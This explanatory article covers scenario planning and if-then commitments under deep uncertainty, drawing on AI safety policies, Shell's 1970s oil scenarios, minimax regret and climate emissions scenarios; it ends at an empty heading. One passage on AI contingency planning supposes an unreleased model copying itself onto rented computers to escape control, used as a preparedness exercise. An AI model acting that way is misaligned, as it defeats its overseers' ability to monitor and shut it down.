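# If-then commitments and scenario planning for AI development

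## Planning when the odds are unknown

Scenario planning and if-then commitments are two ways to prepare for the future when nobody can say with confidence how likely each outcome is. Scenario planners describe several possible futures and work out how a policy would fare in each. A party that makes an if-then commitment names an observation in advance and promises a specific response to it. Armed forces, oil companies and climate scientists used scenarios long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI systems have made if-then commitments, promising stronger protections or a halt if a system proves able to do certain dangerous things. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired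 with guidance from more than 100 experts.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Later writers on the subject still start from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, and it removes most of the doubt by pooling many policies. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual for anyone to form such a group. For example, a manufacturer with a new kind of product has an opinion about its chances but no record of similar launches to check it against.

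Deep uncertainty is a wider idea than Knight's, which concerned probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book from the research organisation RAND, applied the term to decisions in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, one or more of the following: how the main forces at work lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, and how to value them. Because this definition includes disagreement, a question can be deeply uncertain even when every expert feels sure of the answer, if their answers differ.

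More research can increase uncertainty, because new knowledge may reveal processes that nobody had taken into account, as Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel point out in an encyclopedia entry on deep uncertainty. Knowing that somebody's forecast is probably right doesn't help much either. Lempert and colleagues recount that in 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. One predicted that most businesses would communicate by electric transmission and another that three hours would be a long working day, and readers at the time had no way to tell which to believe.

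### Where expected value stalls

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to maximise expected value. An analyst lists the options and the futures that might follow, gives each future a probability *p* and each outcome a value *v*, and computes for every option:

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

Lempert and colleagues call choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted total a "predict-then-act" approach. They accept that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold, and that it suits many short-term problems with few alternatives and some solid grounds for the probabilities.

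When the odds are unknown, calculating expected losses may not settle a decision, as an invented case shows. A company must decide whether to spend $10 million on protecting an AI model against misuse before release. If the model turns out to be dangerous, misuse will cause $200 million of damage without the protection and none with it. If the model is not dangerous, there will be no damage either way. The protection is therefore worth buying if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5 per cent. The company's engineers estimate that probability at 1 per cent, for an expected loss of $2 million, and decline to spend. A regulator estimates it at 20 per cent, for an expected loss of $40 million, and wants the protection. Both have calculated correctly from their own estimates. The average of the two, 10.5 per cent, is high enough to justify the protection, but the engineers have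 no reason to accept an average that includes an estimate they reject.

Disputes over values and causes change the break-even probability. If the regulator values the damage at $2 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.5 per cent, and even the engineers' estimate justifies the spending. If the protection would prevent only a tenth of the original $200 million in damage, the break-even probability rises to 50 per cent, and the regulator's estimate no longer justifies the spending.

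Once everyone knows that the threshold is 5 per cent, they also have a motive to report a figure on whichever side suits them. Lempert and colleagues expected that in long-term policy, parties would choose the probabilities that best support the position they already favour for ideological or financial reasons. They thought climate researchers might one day resolve disagreement over how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, with enough evidence to convince any reasonable party, but they saw no such prospect for the odds that new technology will make emission cuts much cheaper.

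Knight gave a good argument for using probabilities even when the odds are unknown. He observed that a person who faces a single decision turns an opinion into odds and then treats those odds like any others, so whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to what that person does. On this view, engineers who refuse to spend the $10 million have in effect put *p* below 5 per cent, and it would be better for them to admit it. The argument is persuasive for someone who decides alone, but decisions about climate or AI involve many parties, and it gives a group no way to choose between its members' odds.

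A group that keeps looking for the right number risks what *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes as gridlock, where the parties cannot agree on their assumptions, or overconfidence, where they settle on a plan that fails once events depart from the forecast. Lempert and colleagues proposed looking instead for robust strategies, which perform reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of the different parties. Even without agreeing on *p*, the engineers and the regulator might both accept a release to a few hundred vetted customers first, because neither would regret it badly whoever proved right. The drawback of this strategy is that the company loses months of sales unnecessarily if the model was harmless all along.

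### AI development as a case of deep uncertainty

A developer is an organisation that trains AI models. A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Its outputs depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them, and that users can remove a published model's protections more easily. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

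A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For example, testers might compare how far two groups of novices get with a laboratory task, one with the model's help and the other with only a search engine. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as security against theft of the weights or a filter that blocks requests about weapons. A capability threshold, which some authors call a tripwire, is the level of ability at which the existing safeguards are no longer sufficient.

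AI development meets all the conditions for deep uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow because data or energy runs short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems begin to speed up AI research. These paths rest on competing accounts of what drives progress, and past trends cannot show which account is right.

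The probabilities are also in dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and reviewed, compares two sets of forecasts. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while leaders of frontier companies expect a related milestone within one to four years. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of the milestone. But Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

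Two people who accept the same forecast may still want different policies because they hold different values. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation differently.

Sarma and colleagues argue that some inputs to AI forecasts have real predictive value, including trends in computing power and the regular relationship between training resources and performance. Predict-then-act planning, however, requires the probability of a particular harm, which is hard to derive from such trends. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a government requires that probability. The United Kingdom's National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and it leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have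 an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. It can easily omit a danger from a technology that does not yet exist, however severe that danger would be.

Policymakers who act early may entrench useless rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A conditional approach is attractive because it lets policymakers decide now what they will do if particular evidence arrives.

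### Four kinds of "if"

Conditional statements about AI are easy to confuse because very different claims use the word "if." The examples below all concern a hypothetical model that can coach a person with no scientific training through the production of a dangerous virus.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditional projection | If developers double the computing power they use for training every year, some model will be able to coach a novice by 2029. |
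| Scenario | What if criminals stole such a model in 2029, and the authorities learned of the theft only from the first patients? |
| Contingency plan | If anyone steals such a model, the health ministry will call in the suppliers of synthetic DNA the same day and stop all unscreened orders. |
| Commitment | If our tests show that a model can coach a novice, we will not release it until safeguards block that help. |

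A conditional projection, also called a conditional forecast, states what would follow if stated assumptions held. The one in the table is wrong only if developers double their computing power every year and no such model exists by 2029. If they slow down, the projection is untested. A projection is harder to test when it includes a probability. If this one gave such a model a 30 per cent chance, neither the model's arrival nor its absence would refute the forecaster. A critic would need Knight's group of similar instances, in this case many forecasts made at 30 per cent, to count how often the events occurred. That group barely exists for advanced AI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration.

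A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, and its author doesn't claim that it will happen. The scenario in the table would be just as good if the theft didn't happen in 2029, or ever. According to Lempert and colleagues, participants in a planning exercise may think a scenario exceedingly unlikely, but nobody should be able to prove it impossible, and each event in it should follow from the ones before. They add that a single scenario is of little use without others. So the fair criticisms of a scenario are that it contradicts itself or that it doesn't change anyone's plans.

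A contingency plan is a set of actions for a particular event, and it can fail when it is used. To find failures early, Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers today, then asking who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. Any question that planners can't answer is a gap in the plan. A complete plan can still fail if it was made for the wrong event. Pandemic influenza was the top risk on the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and by their account the preparations failed against COVID-19 because planners had not allowed for people who spread the disease without symptoms. Some plans also specify what to monitor and what reading should trigger the response, so that it has time to work. Even if a contingency plan has faults, the agency that made it can quickly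 rewrite it without wronging anyone.

A commitment differs in that other people rely on it. The company in the table breaks its promise if its tests show the ability and it releases the model without the safeguards. It does not break the promise if the ability never appears. It can also do exactly what it promised and still fail to prevent harm, because users get around the safeguards. Breaches are harder to judge when the wording is vague. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block the promised action. A company may also withdraw its promise before the condition is met, which leaves outsiders to argue over whether the withdrawal is a breach.

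The term "if-then" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues used "if-then framework" for the prediction-based analysis they wanted to replace, in which policymakers should take the recommended action if the analyst's model of the world and scale of values are correct. In an if-then commitment for AI, the "if" is something people can check, such as a test result. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say that such commitments partly avoid the need for prediction, since the parties settle who will act and how without having to say when. Somebody still has to guess which abilities to test for and how long the safeguards will take to build.

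Planners and developers need to ask whether scenarios and if-then commitments help people anticipate what is coming, and whether they make anyone act when it comes. A method can do one without the other. An official may read an excellent scenario, recognise the danger as it approaches and still do nothing. Harm may also come from an ability that nobody thought to test, even if the company that built the system honours its commitment in full.

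## How scenario planning works and whether it helps

### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn took scenarios from military planning into business. At RAND he studied how a nuclear war might start and what would follow, and he became notorious for arguing that a country could survive one. He left in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to companies. The oil company Shell was an early client, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history of British energy policy in the 1970s. Corporate planners were receptive because they had lost faith in their forecasts, which extended recent economic data and left out political and social upheaval. By the end of the 1960s, many of them thought companies had invested millions in futures that would never come, according to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017).

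Shell had a forecasting system of this kind. From 1965 its managers planned six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue, but new oil projects took too long for a six-year plan to be enough. In 1967 the Shell planner Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who worked for Shell's French company, joined an exercise that Kahn led on the world up to 2000. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) reports that the Hudson Institute's work produced one world of free trade and harmony and another of protectionism and state control. Wack also tried the method in France. He combined the possible answers to two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market, to get four scenarios.

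The French trial was a disappointment. Wack (1985), in the first of two *Harvard Business Review* articles titled *Scenarios*, admits that combining obvious uncertainties produced only simplistic, conflicting strategies. Shell's planners in London repeated the mistake in 1971, when they showed four consistent and reasonable scenarios to top managers, who could not see what to do with them.

Wack decided that planners had to separate what was already settled from what was still open. In his example, heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, and anyone who knows the river can then predict that the water will reach Allahabad in three or four days and Benares two days after that. He called such consequences "predetermined elements" and looked for them in the oil market. Demand for imported oil was about to rise much faster than before. Producers with the largest reserves, such as Saudi Arabia,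 already earned nearly as much as they could usefully spend, so they would gain more by leaving oil in the ground than by pumping it. Wack concluded that a shortage was coming and that only its date and severity were uncertain.

In September 1972 the planners presented this conclusion with a second group of scenarios, written to be hard to believe. One described what would have to happen for Shell's business to continue as usual. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once. Producing countries would have to willingly run down their reserves to suit their customers. And there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, since no spare capacity would remain to cover it. By Wack's account, this "three-miracles" scenario got the managers' attention because it showed them how much they were assuming in their existing plans.

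### How much credit the scenarios deserve

In October 1973 oil-producing states cut output and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. By then, Shell's planners had warned the governments of the main consuming countries, and its head office had asked the largest refining and marketing companies to check their strategies against two scenarios of disruption. Wack also credits the scenarios with a decision to give Shell's national companies more independence, which helped them adjust faster later. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* adds that Shell expanded its capacity to turn heavy fuels, which have substitutes, into light fuels, which are harder to replace, and that it profited when prices rose. If true, this would be the most direct commercial benefit, but the claim needs better support than a teaching website.

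Shell (2013), in a book for the fortieth anniversary of its scenarios, gave the episode a chapter as a "scenario success", but the internal documents are less flattering. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, had privately told its chairman to expect $10 to $12, and he says the actual rise matched that. He also dates "the Rapids", Shell's name for the coming turbulence, to an October 1974 report, a year after the embargo, but Wack places the Rapids in the 1973 scenarios, and Andersson says Shell's planners began work on them in 1971. Jefferson does confirm that a May 1973 planning paper warned governments about a threat from the oil market, although the paper described its scenario as an extreme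 assumption.

Other oil companies expected trouble too. Andersson mentions a study in which BP foresaw that the producers' organisation OPEC would constrain supply, and Turnbull notes that other companies also warned governments of shortages. If companies without scenarios reached the same conclusion, Shell's foresight cannot be credited entirely to its scenarios. Some decisions Shell based on its scenarios also turned out badly. A 1971 scenario with a large role for coal and nuclear power encouraged Shell to buy half of a reactor business, Gulf General Atomics, in 1973. Jefferson calls the purchase costly, and Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor at a profit.

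Historians disagree about how much the scenarios achieved at Shell. Fosbrook questions the link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success, and argues that business journalists and publishers built the legend of Wack as a visionary. Turnbull accepts much of this but concludes from Wack's papers that his work did influence the company. The record supports the modest claim that the scenarios persuaded Shell's leaders to take a disruption seriously and to warn others about it. The scenarios had less effect further down the company. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios, and he says it took the embargo to convince any remaining doubters.

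### The two-axis method

In his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991), Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team after Wack, popularised a procedure that planners now commonly use. It has the same layout as Wack's French trial, with two uncertainties and four futures. A hypothetical port authority with an empty waterfront site could use the procedure as follows.

1. The planners choose the decision that the scenarios are meant to inform, and how far ahead to look. The port authority must decide how to use its site for the next 30 years.
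2. They list the driving forces, meaning developments outside their control that could change which option is best. Then they set aside the ones that are already settled. Shipping lines have ordered larger vessels, for example, so larger vessels will come in every scenario.
3. They pick the two uncertain forces that matter most to the decision. For the port, these are whether trade grows and whether a rival port along the coast expands. The two should be able to vary separately, because otherwise some combinations will make no sense.
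4. They cross the two forces to get four futures, and write a story for each that explains how the world got there.
5. They work out how each option would fare in each story.
6. They choose signposts, quantities that would show early on which future is arriving. The port might monitor its own container traffic and the rival's applications for building permits.

Most of the time in scenario planning goes into choosing and preparing the participants. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the engine maker Rolls-Royce planned for 2040. The company picked about 25 middle and senior managers from different units and locations for a three-day workshop in 2016, and asked them to study a wide range of topics first.

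Two axes keep the number of stories manageable. Wack came to think that the six in his own 1972 set were far too many. His second article opens with a futurist who has just presented six scenarios, which Wack calls beautifully written and, when pressed, "impenetrable". The drawback of using only two axes is that the planners treat everything else as background. If a new canal would change the port's prospects more than the rival could, but the planners did not choose it as an axis, comparing the four stories will not show its importance. The procedure can also fail as Wack's French trial did, because a hurried group will tend to choose the two uncertainties that everyone has already thought of.

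### Choosing an option that is never the best

The port authority can build a large container terminal, build a small one with foundations for a later extension, or lease the land for storage at a fixed rent. The table shows the net gain from each option over 30 years, in millions of dollars, using invented figures. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the gain from the best option in that scenario minus the gain from the option shown.

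| Option | Trade grows, rival stays small | Trade grows, rival expands | Trade is flat, rival stays small | Trade is flat, rival expands | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large terminal | 300 (0) | 120 (0) | −60 (100) | −160 (200) | 200 |
| Small terminal | 220 (80) | 100 (20) | 10 (30) | −40 (80) | 80 |
| Lease | 40 (260) | 40 (80) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 260 |

The small terminal is never the best option, since the large terminal earns more if trade grows and the lease earns more if trade is flat. But with the small terminal, the port can fall at most $80 million short of what it could have earned, compared with $200 million for the large terminal and $260 million for the lease. This shortfall is called regret. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the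 small terminal. The rule needs no probabilities, so it is useful to a group that cannot agree on any.

Wack's team at Shell made a similar comparison. They wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for it too soon. It took roughly 5 years to bring a new plant into service and 15 to pay one off.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, which is a weakness when people know something about them. Suppose everyone at the port agreed that there was a 70 per cent chance of growing trade and a small rival, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other three scenarios. The large terminal would then have an expected value of $200 million, compared with $161 million for the small one, but the port would still choose the small one under minimax regret.

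A stranger flaw in the rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a quay for cruise ships. It would break even in three scenarios but earn $250 million if trade is flat and the rival expands, because this harbour could then take the cruise ships the rival pushes out. The quay's largest regret is $300 million, so the port rejects it. However, including the quay raises the best possible result in the last column from $40 million to $250 million, which raises the small terminal's regret there to $290 million. The lease's largest regret is still $260 million, so the rule now favours the lease, even though the results of the terminal and the lease are the same as before in every scenario. Planners can use minimax regret to find options worth discussing, but they should be suspicious of a result that depends on who drew up the list.

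### Experiments on scenario planning

The port cannot rerun the next 30 years without its workshop, so researchers have mostly tested how scenarios affect people's judgement. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched the literature for their paper *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* and found only three earlier experiments, all with students. The two that measured confidence reached contradictory results.

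For *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the psychologist Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and to give a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they had worked with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less confident. This was encouraging, because planners are often overconfident, but Schoemaker had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek included one in a 1996 study, in which psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one study had a control group, or because the business students knew more about their subject.

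The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, found that scenarios made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and that the students rated their own decisions more highly. An earlier field study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but it could not rule out that successful companies are more likely to spend money on scenarios.

Phadnis and colleagues worked with practitioners instead. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport bodies (a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency), each of which wanted advice on real investments over 30 years. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics. Each read one of three or four scenarios, assigned at random within each type of employer, then discussed it in a group and judged which investments would be useful or wasteful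 in it. In the afternoon the groups met to compare results. Participants said whether the agency should make each investment, and how sure they were, three times: before the workshop, after working on their own scenario and after seeing all of them.

Many people changed their minds, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the state transport department, 189 of 343 judgements (55 per cent) changed between the first questionnaire and the last. At the port, 198 of 285 changed (69 per cent), while average confidence was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. People who had been certain at the start were the least likely to change their judgements. After a single scenario, 37 per cent of their judgements at the port had changed, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements.

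The federal workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose between strategies ranging from funding specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure and deciding later. The share of recommendations for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and the share for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is the best evidence that scenarios push people towards options like the small terminal, though specific projects remained the most popular choice.

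None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed the advice of everyone they had invited. The participants also spent a day listening to other experts, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. Phadnis and colleagues add that the participants were not accountable for their recommendations and used the scenarios only once, whereas a company like Shell uses them continually.

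### Why a good story seems likely

One result from the port workshop can count for or against scenario planning. After reading a single scenario, participants who changed their judgement of an investment tended to change it to suit that scenario. When their group had found the investment useful in the scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 per cent of the changes were against it. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the scenario helped experts see strengths and weaknesses they had missed. But the question was about the real future, and the scenarios were randomly assigned and gave no evidence that the futures they described would happen. So the participants may simply have overestimated how likely their own scenario was.

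Psychologists have good reason to suspect this. The probability that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and it can never be higher than the probability of either event alone. People often judge otherwise, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In a paper of 1983 they described a test on professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul the year before. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although every future with both events in it is also a future in which relations are suspended. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and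 a break with a reason was easier to imagine.

Scenario writers deliberately give reasons for each event, because a story is convincing when each event follows from the ones before it. But every detail they add to make the scenario more believable also makes it less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 33 per cent chance of coming true.

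Using several scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes having specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their probabilities for many outcomes at once, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the more open-minded experts, who were the better forecasters in Tetlock's other tests. They could see how each scenario might come true and gave some credit to all of them.

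### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the method answer that nobody should read probabilities into a scenario. The former Shell planners Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers wrote in the Harvard Business Review (2013) that scenario planning at Shell had never really been about predicting the future. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes scenarios as credible alternative stories that help a company challenge its assumptions and test its plans. Wack mainly wanted to change how managers pictured the world, because they only consider actions that make sense within that picture. On this view, Tetlock's experts did badly at a task scenarios were never meant for. It may even be useful for managers to overestimate a serious danger for a while if their company has been treating it as impossible.

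This is a fair answer to the charge that scenarios make poor forecasts. But a manager who moves money towards a danger because a scenario made it vivid has still acted as if it were more probable, even if no one stated a number, and has less money for everything else. Shell's purchase of a reactor business shows how expensive that can be. And if scenarios were never meant to predict, their defenders can't cite the 1973 oil shock as evidence that the method works.

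Researchers could test the claim about attention by randomly assigning planning teams to either a scenario workshop or an equally long discussion with the same experts and background papers. For a year afterwards, both groups would receive the same news, in which the researchers had placed early signs of several developments, only some of which had appeared in the scenarios. If scenarios make people more alert in general, the scenario teams should notice more signs of both kinds of development than the discussion teams do. If they notice only signs of developments in their scenarios, and miss more of the rest than the discussion teams do, the workshop has narrowed their attention.

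Researchers would also have to count what the teams did afterwards, such as the budgets they moved or the plans they rewrote. Most companies that write scenarios find it difficult to base real decisions on them, according to the management magazine strategy+business. Until someone runs such a trial, planners can at least guard against the error Tetlock found. They can write down their probabilities before anyone reads a scenario and, if the figures rise afterwards, ask what new evidence the scenario contained.

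## Reference scenarios in climate science

A reference scenario is one that many researchers use as a common input. Climate researchers have to share scenarios because results from different groups are hard to compare when each group assumes a different future. Shell's planners wrote scenarios for their own managers, so other companies didn't need to use the same ones.

### Why researchers share their assumptions

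Researchers can use physics to estimate how much the planet will warm if people emit a given amount of greenhouse gas, but not how much people will emit. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), a post by the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, lists developments since the 1980s that changed emissions and were hard to predict. They include fracking, cheaper renewable energy, and climate policies that governments adopted and later reversed. According to *Model calibration using ESEm v1.0.0* (2021), natural variability and differences between climate models can account for most of the uncertainty about temperature over the next 30 to 40 years, but by the end of the century most of it comes from emissions.

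Sharing emissions scenarios makes projections from different climate laboratories easier to compare. Suppose one laboratory projects 2°C of warming by 2100 and another projects 4°C. If each chose its own emissions, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about the atmosphere or about how much coal people will burn. If both started from the same emissions, the difference must come from their climate models. Full climate models also need so much computing power that each laboratory can run only a few scenarios, and the results are of little use to others unless the laboratories pick the same few.

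The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), part of the World Climate Research Programme, gives dozens of modelling centres identical inputs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses the centres' results in its assessment reports.

### From a storyline to its impacts

Researchers take several steps to get from an imagined society to a projected crop failure. The highest-emissions scenario in CMIP's newest set, called "High", is a good example. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe its storyline in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers, and climate policy collapses. Renewable energy may also stop getting cheaper, for instance because materials for solar panels and batteries become scarce in some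 regions.

Modellers turn the storyline into emissions with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, energy and land use. The model calculates how much fuel people burn and how much forest they clear. In the High scenario, people emit 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) a year by 2100, about a third more than today, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026).

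The next step is to work out how much of the emitted CO₂ stays in the air, since oceans and plants absorb part of it. In earlier rounds, CMIP gave every climate model the same CO₂ concentrations, so the results did not reflect the uncertainty about how much the oceans and plants will keep absorbing as the planet warms. In the current round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle calculate the concentration themselves.

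Higher concentrations change the planet's energy balance. Radiative forcing is the size of that change, in watts per square metre (W/m²), usually compared with the time before industrialisation. When the forcing is positive, the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. For CO₂ alone, a common approximation is

forcing = 5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*₀)

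where *C*₀ is the original concentration, *C* is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the concentration produces a forcing of about 3.7 W/m², and doubling it again adds another 3.7. Researchers express the effects of methane, and of soot and other particles, in the same unit, so they can add up many pollutants into one number.

Climate models then calculate how temperature and rainfall respond to the forcing, and their results differ widely. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) compares one model that eventually warms by 2.5°C after a doubling of CO₂ with another that warms by 5.3°C.

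In the last step, other researchers use the simulated climate to estimate impacts on crops, rivers or health. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams who produced the emissions to leave climate damage out of their economic models, because impact researchers would otherwise count it twice. The economy in the High scenario therefore grows as if warming did it no harm. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept that High is plausible only on this assumption, which matters most in the hottest scenarios.

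### From IS92 to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

In 1992 the IPCC published six scenarios, IS92a to IS92f. Many researchers used only IS92a, which was near the middle, and treated it as the expected future. In 2000 the IPCC replaced the set with the 40 scenarios in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). SRES used two axes, as the port authority did in the previous section. One was whether societies would put the economy or the environment first, and the other was whether the world would become more global or more regional. Each of the four combinations had its own storyline. None of the 40 scenarios included new policies to limit climate change.

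Total CO₂ emissions over the 21st century range from about 3,600 billion tonnes in the lowest of the main SRES scenarios to 7,700 billion in the highest, based on figures in *Implications of "peak oil" for atmospheric CO2 and climate* (2007). According to the paper, the high scenarios depended on people finding and burning huge amounts of fossil fuel that was then undiscovered or too expensive to extract. Critics later made a similar objection to RCP8.5.

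With SRES, climate modellers had to wait for the storylines and emissions before starting. The next generation of researchers first chose four paths for radiative forcing that covered most of the range in published research, so that modellers could start at once, and left the social storylines for later. They called the four paths Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) and named each after its approximate forcing in 2100: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. People sometimes mistake the numbers for degrees of warming.

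The storylines followed in 2017 as five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which differ in how hard it is for society to cut emissions and to adapt to a changed climate. Both are easy in SSP1, a world that turns towards sustainability, and difficult in SSP3, a world of regional rivalry. In SSP4, cutting emissions is fairly easy, but inequality makes adaptation hard for the poor. In SSP5, people are rich enough to adapt, but their dependence on fossil fuels makes emissions hard to cut. SSP2 lies in the middle on both.

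Researchers can combine the five societies with the forcing levels in a matrix. A health researcher might take a forcing of 4.5 W/m² and estimate heat deaths in SSP1 and SSP3. The climate is the same in both, so the difference shows how much poverty and weak institutions add to the danger. Or the researcher could keep SSP3 and compare forcings of 4.5 and 7.0 to see how many lives lower emissions would save in that society. This works because CO₂ mixes throughout the atmosphere, so the warming doesn't depend on which country emitted it. But some cells are empty. In the original modelling, only SSP5 produced enough emissions to reach 8.5, and no team could get SSP3 down to 2.6, because its governments cooperate too little.

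A name such as SSP2-4.5 identifies one cell of the matrix. For five of these cells, the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) estimated average warming in 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900:

| Scenario | Society | Best estimate | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Sustainability | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | Sustainability | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | Middle of the road | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
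| SSP3-7.0 | Regional rivalry | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Fossil-fuelled development | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

Each row is a conditional projection. If emissions follow SSP2-4.5, the IPCC puts the chance that warming will be between 2.1 and 3.5°C at 90 per cent or more. That probability covers only the climate's response to the emissions. The table does not show how likely the world is to follow any of the five scenarios.

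### The 2026 set

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the current set in April 2026, for the seventh round of CMIP. Its seven scenarios are named for their emissions. "Medium" continues the climate policies in force in 2025 and leaves out pledges that no policy yet supports. "Low" and "Very Low" involve rapid cuts. In three others, governments delay and then cut emissions steeply later in the century. The designers dropped the old scenarios that assumed no climate policy, since most large economies now have some.

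The new scenarios span a narrower range of warming than the old ones. Hausfather ran both sets through the same simple climate model, and the new scenarios reached 1.6 to 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the old ones. The Medium scenario reached 2.9°C. These figures are preliminary because the full climate models only began their runs in 2026. The High scenario emits about 3,820 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2024 to 2100, half the total in SSP5-8.5. The bottom of the range rose because emissions did not fall in the early 2020s as they do in SSP1-1.9, and temporary warming above 1.5°C now seems unavoidable.

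The top of the range fell again between the April design and the final data. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of the high scenarios, reports in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that CO₂ from fossil fuels up to 2100 in the High scenario fell from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April placeholder to 3,438 billion in the final version.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

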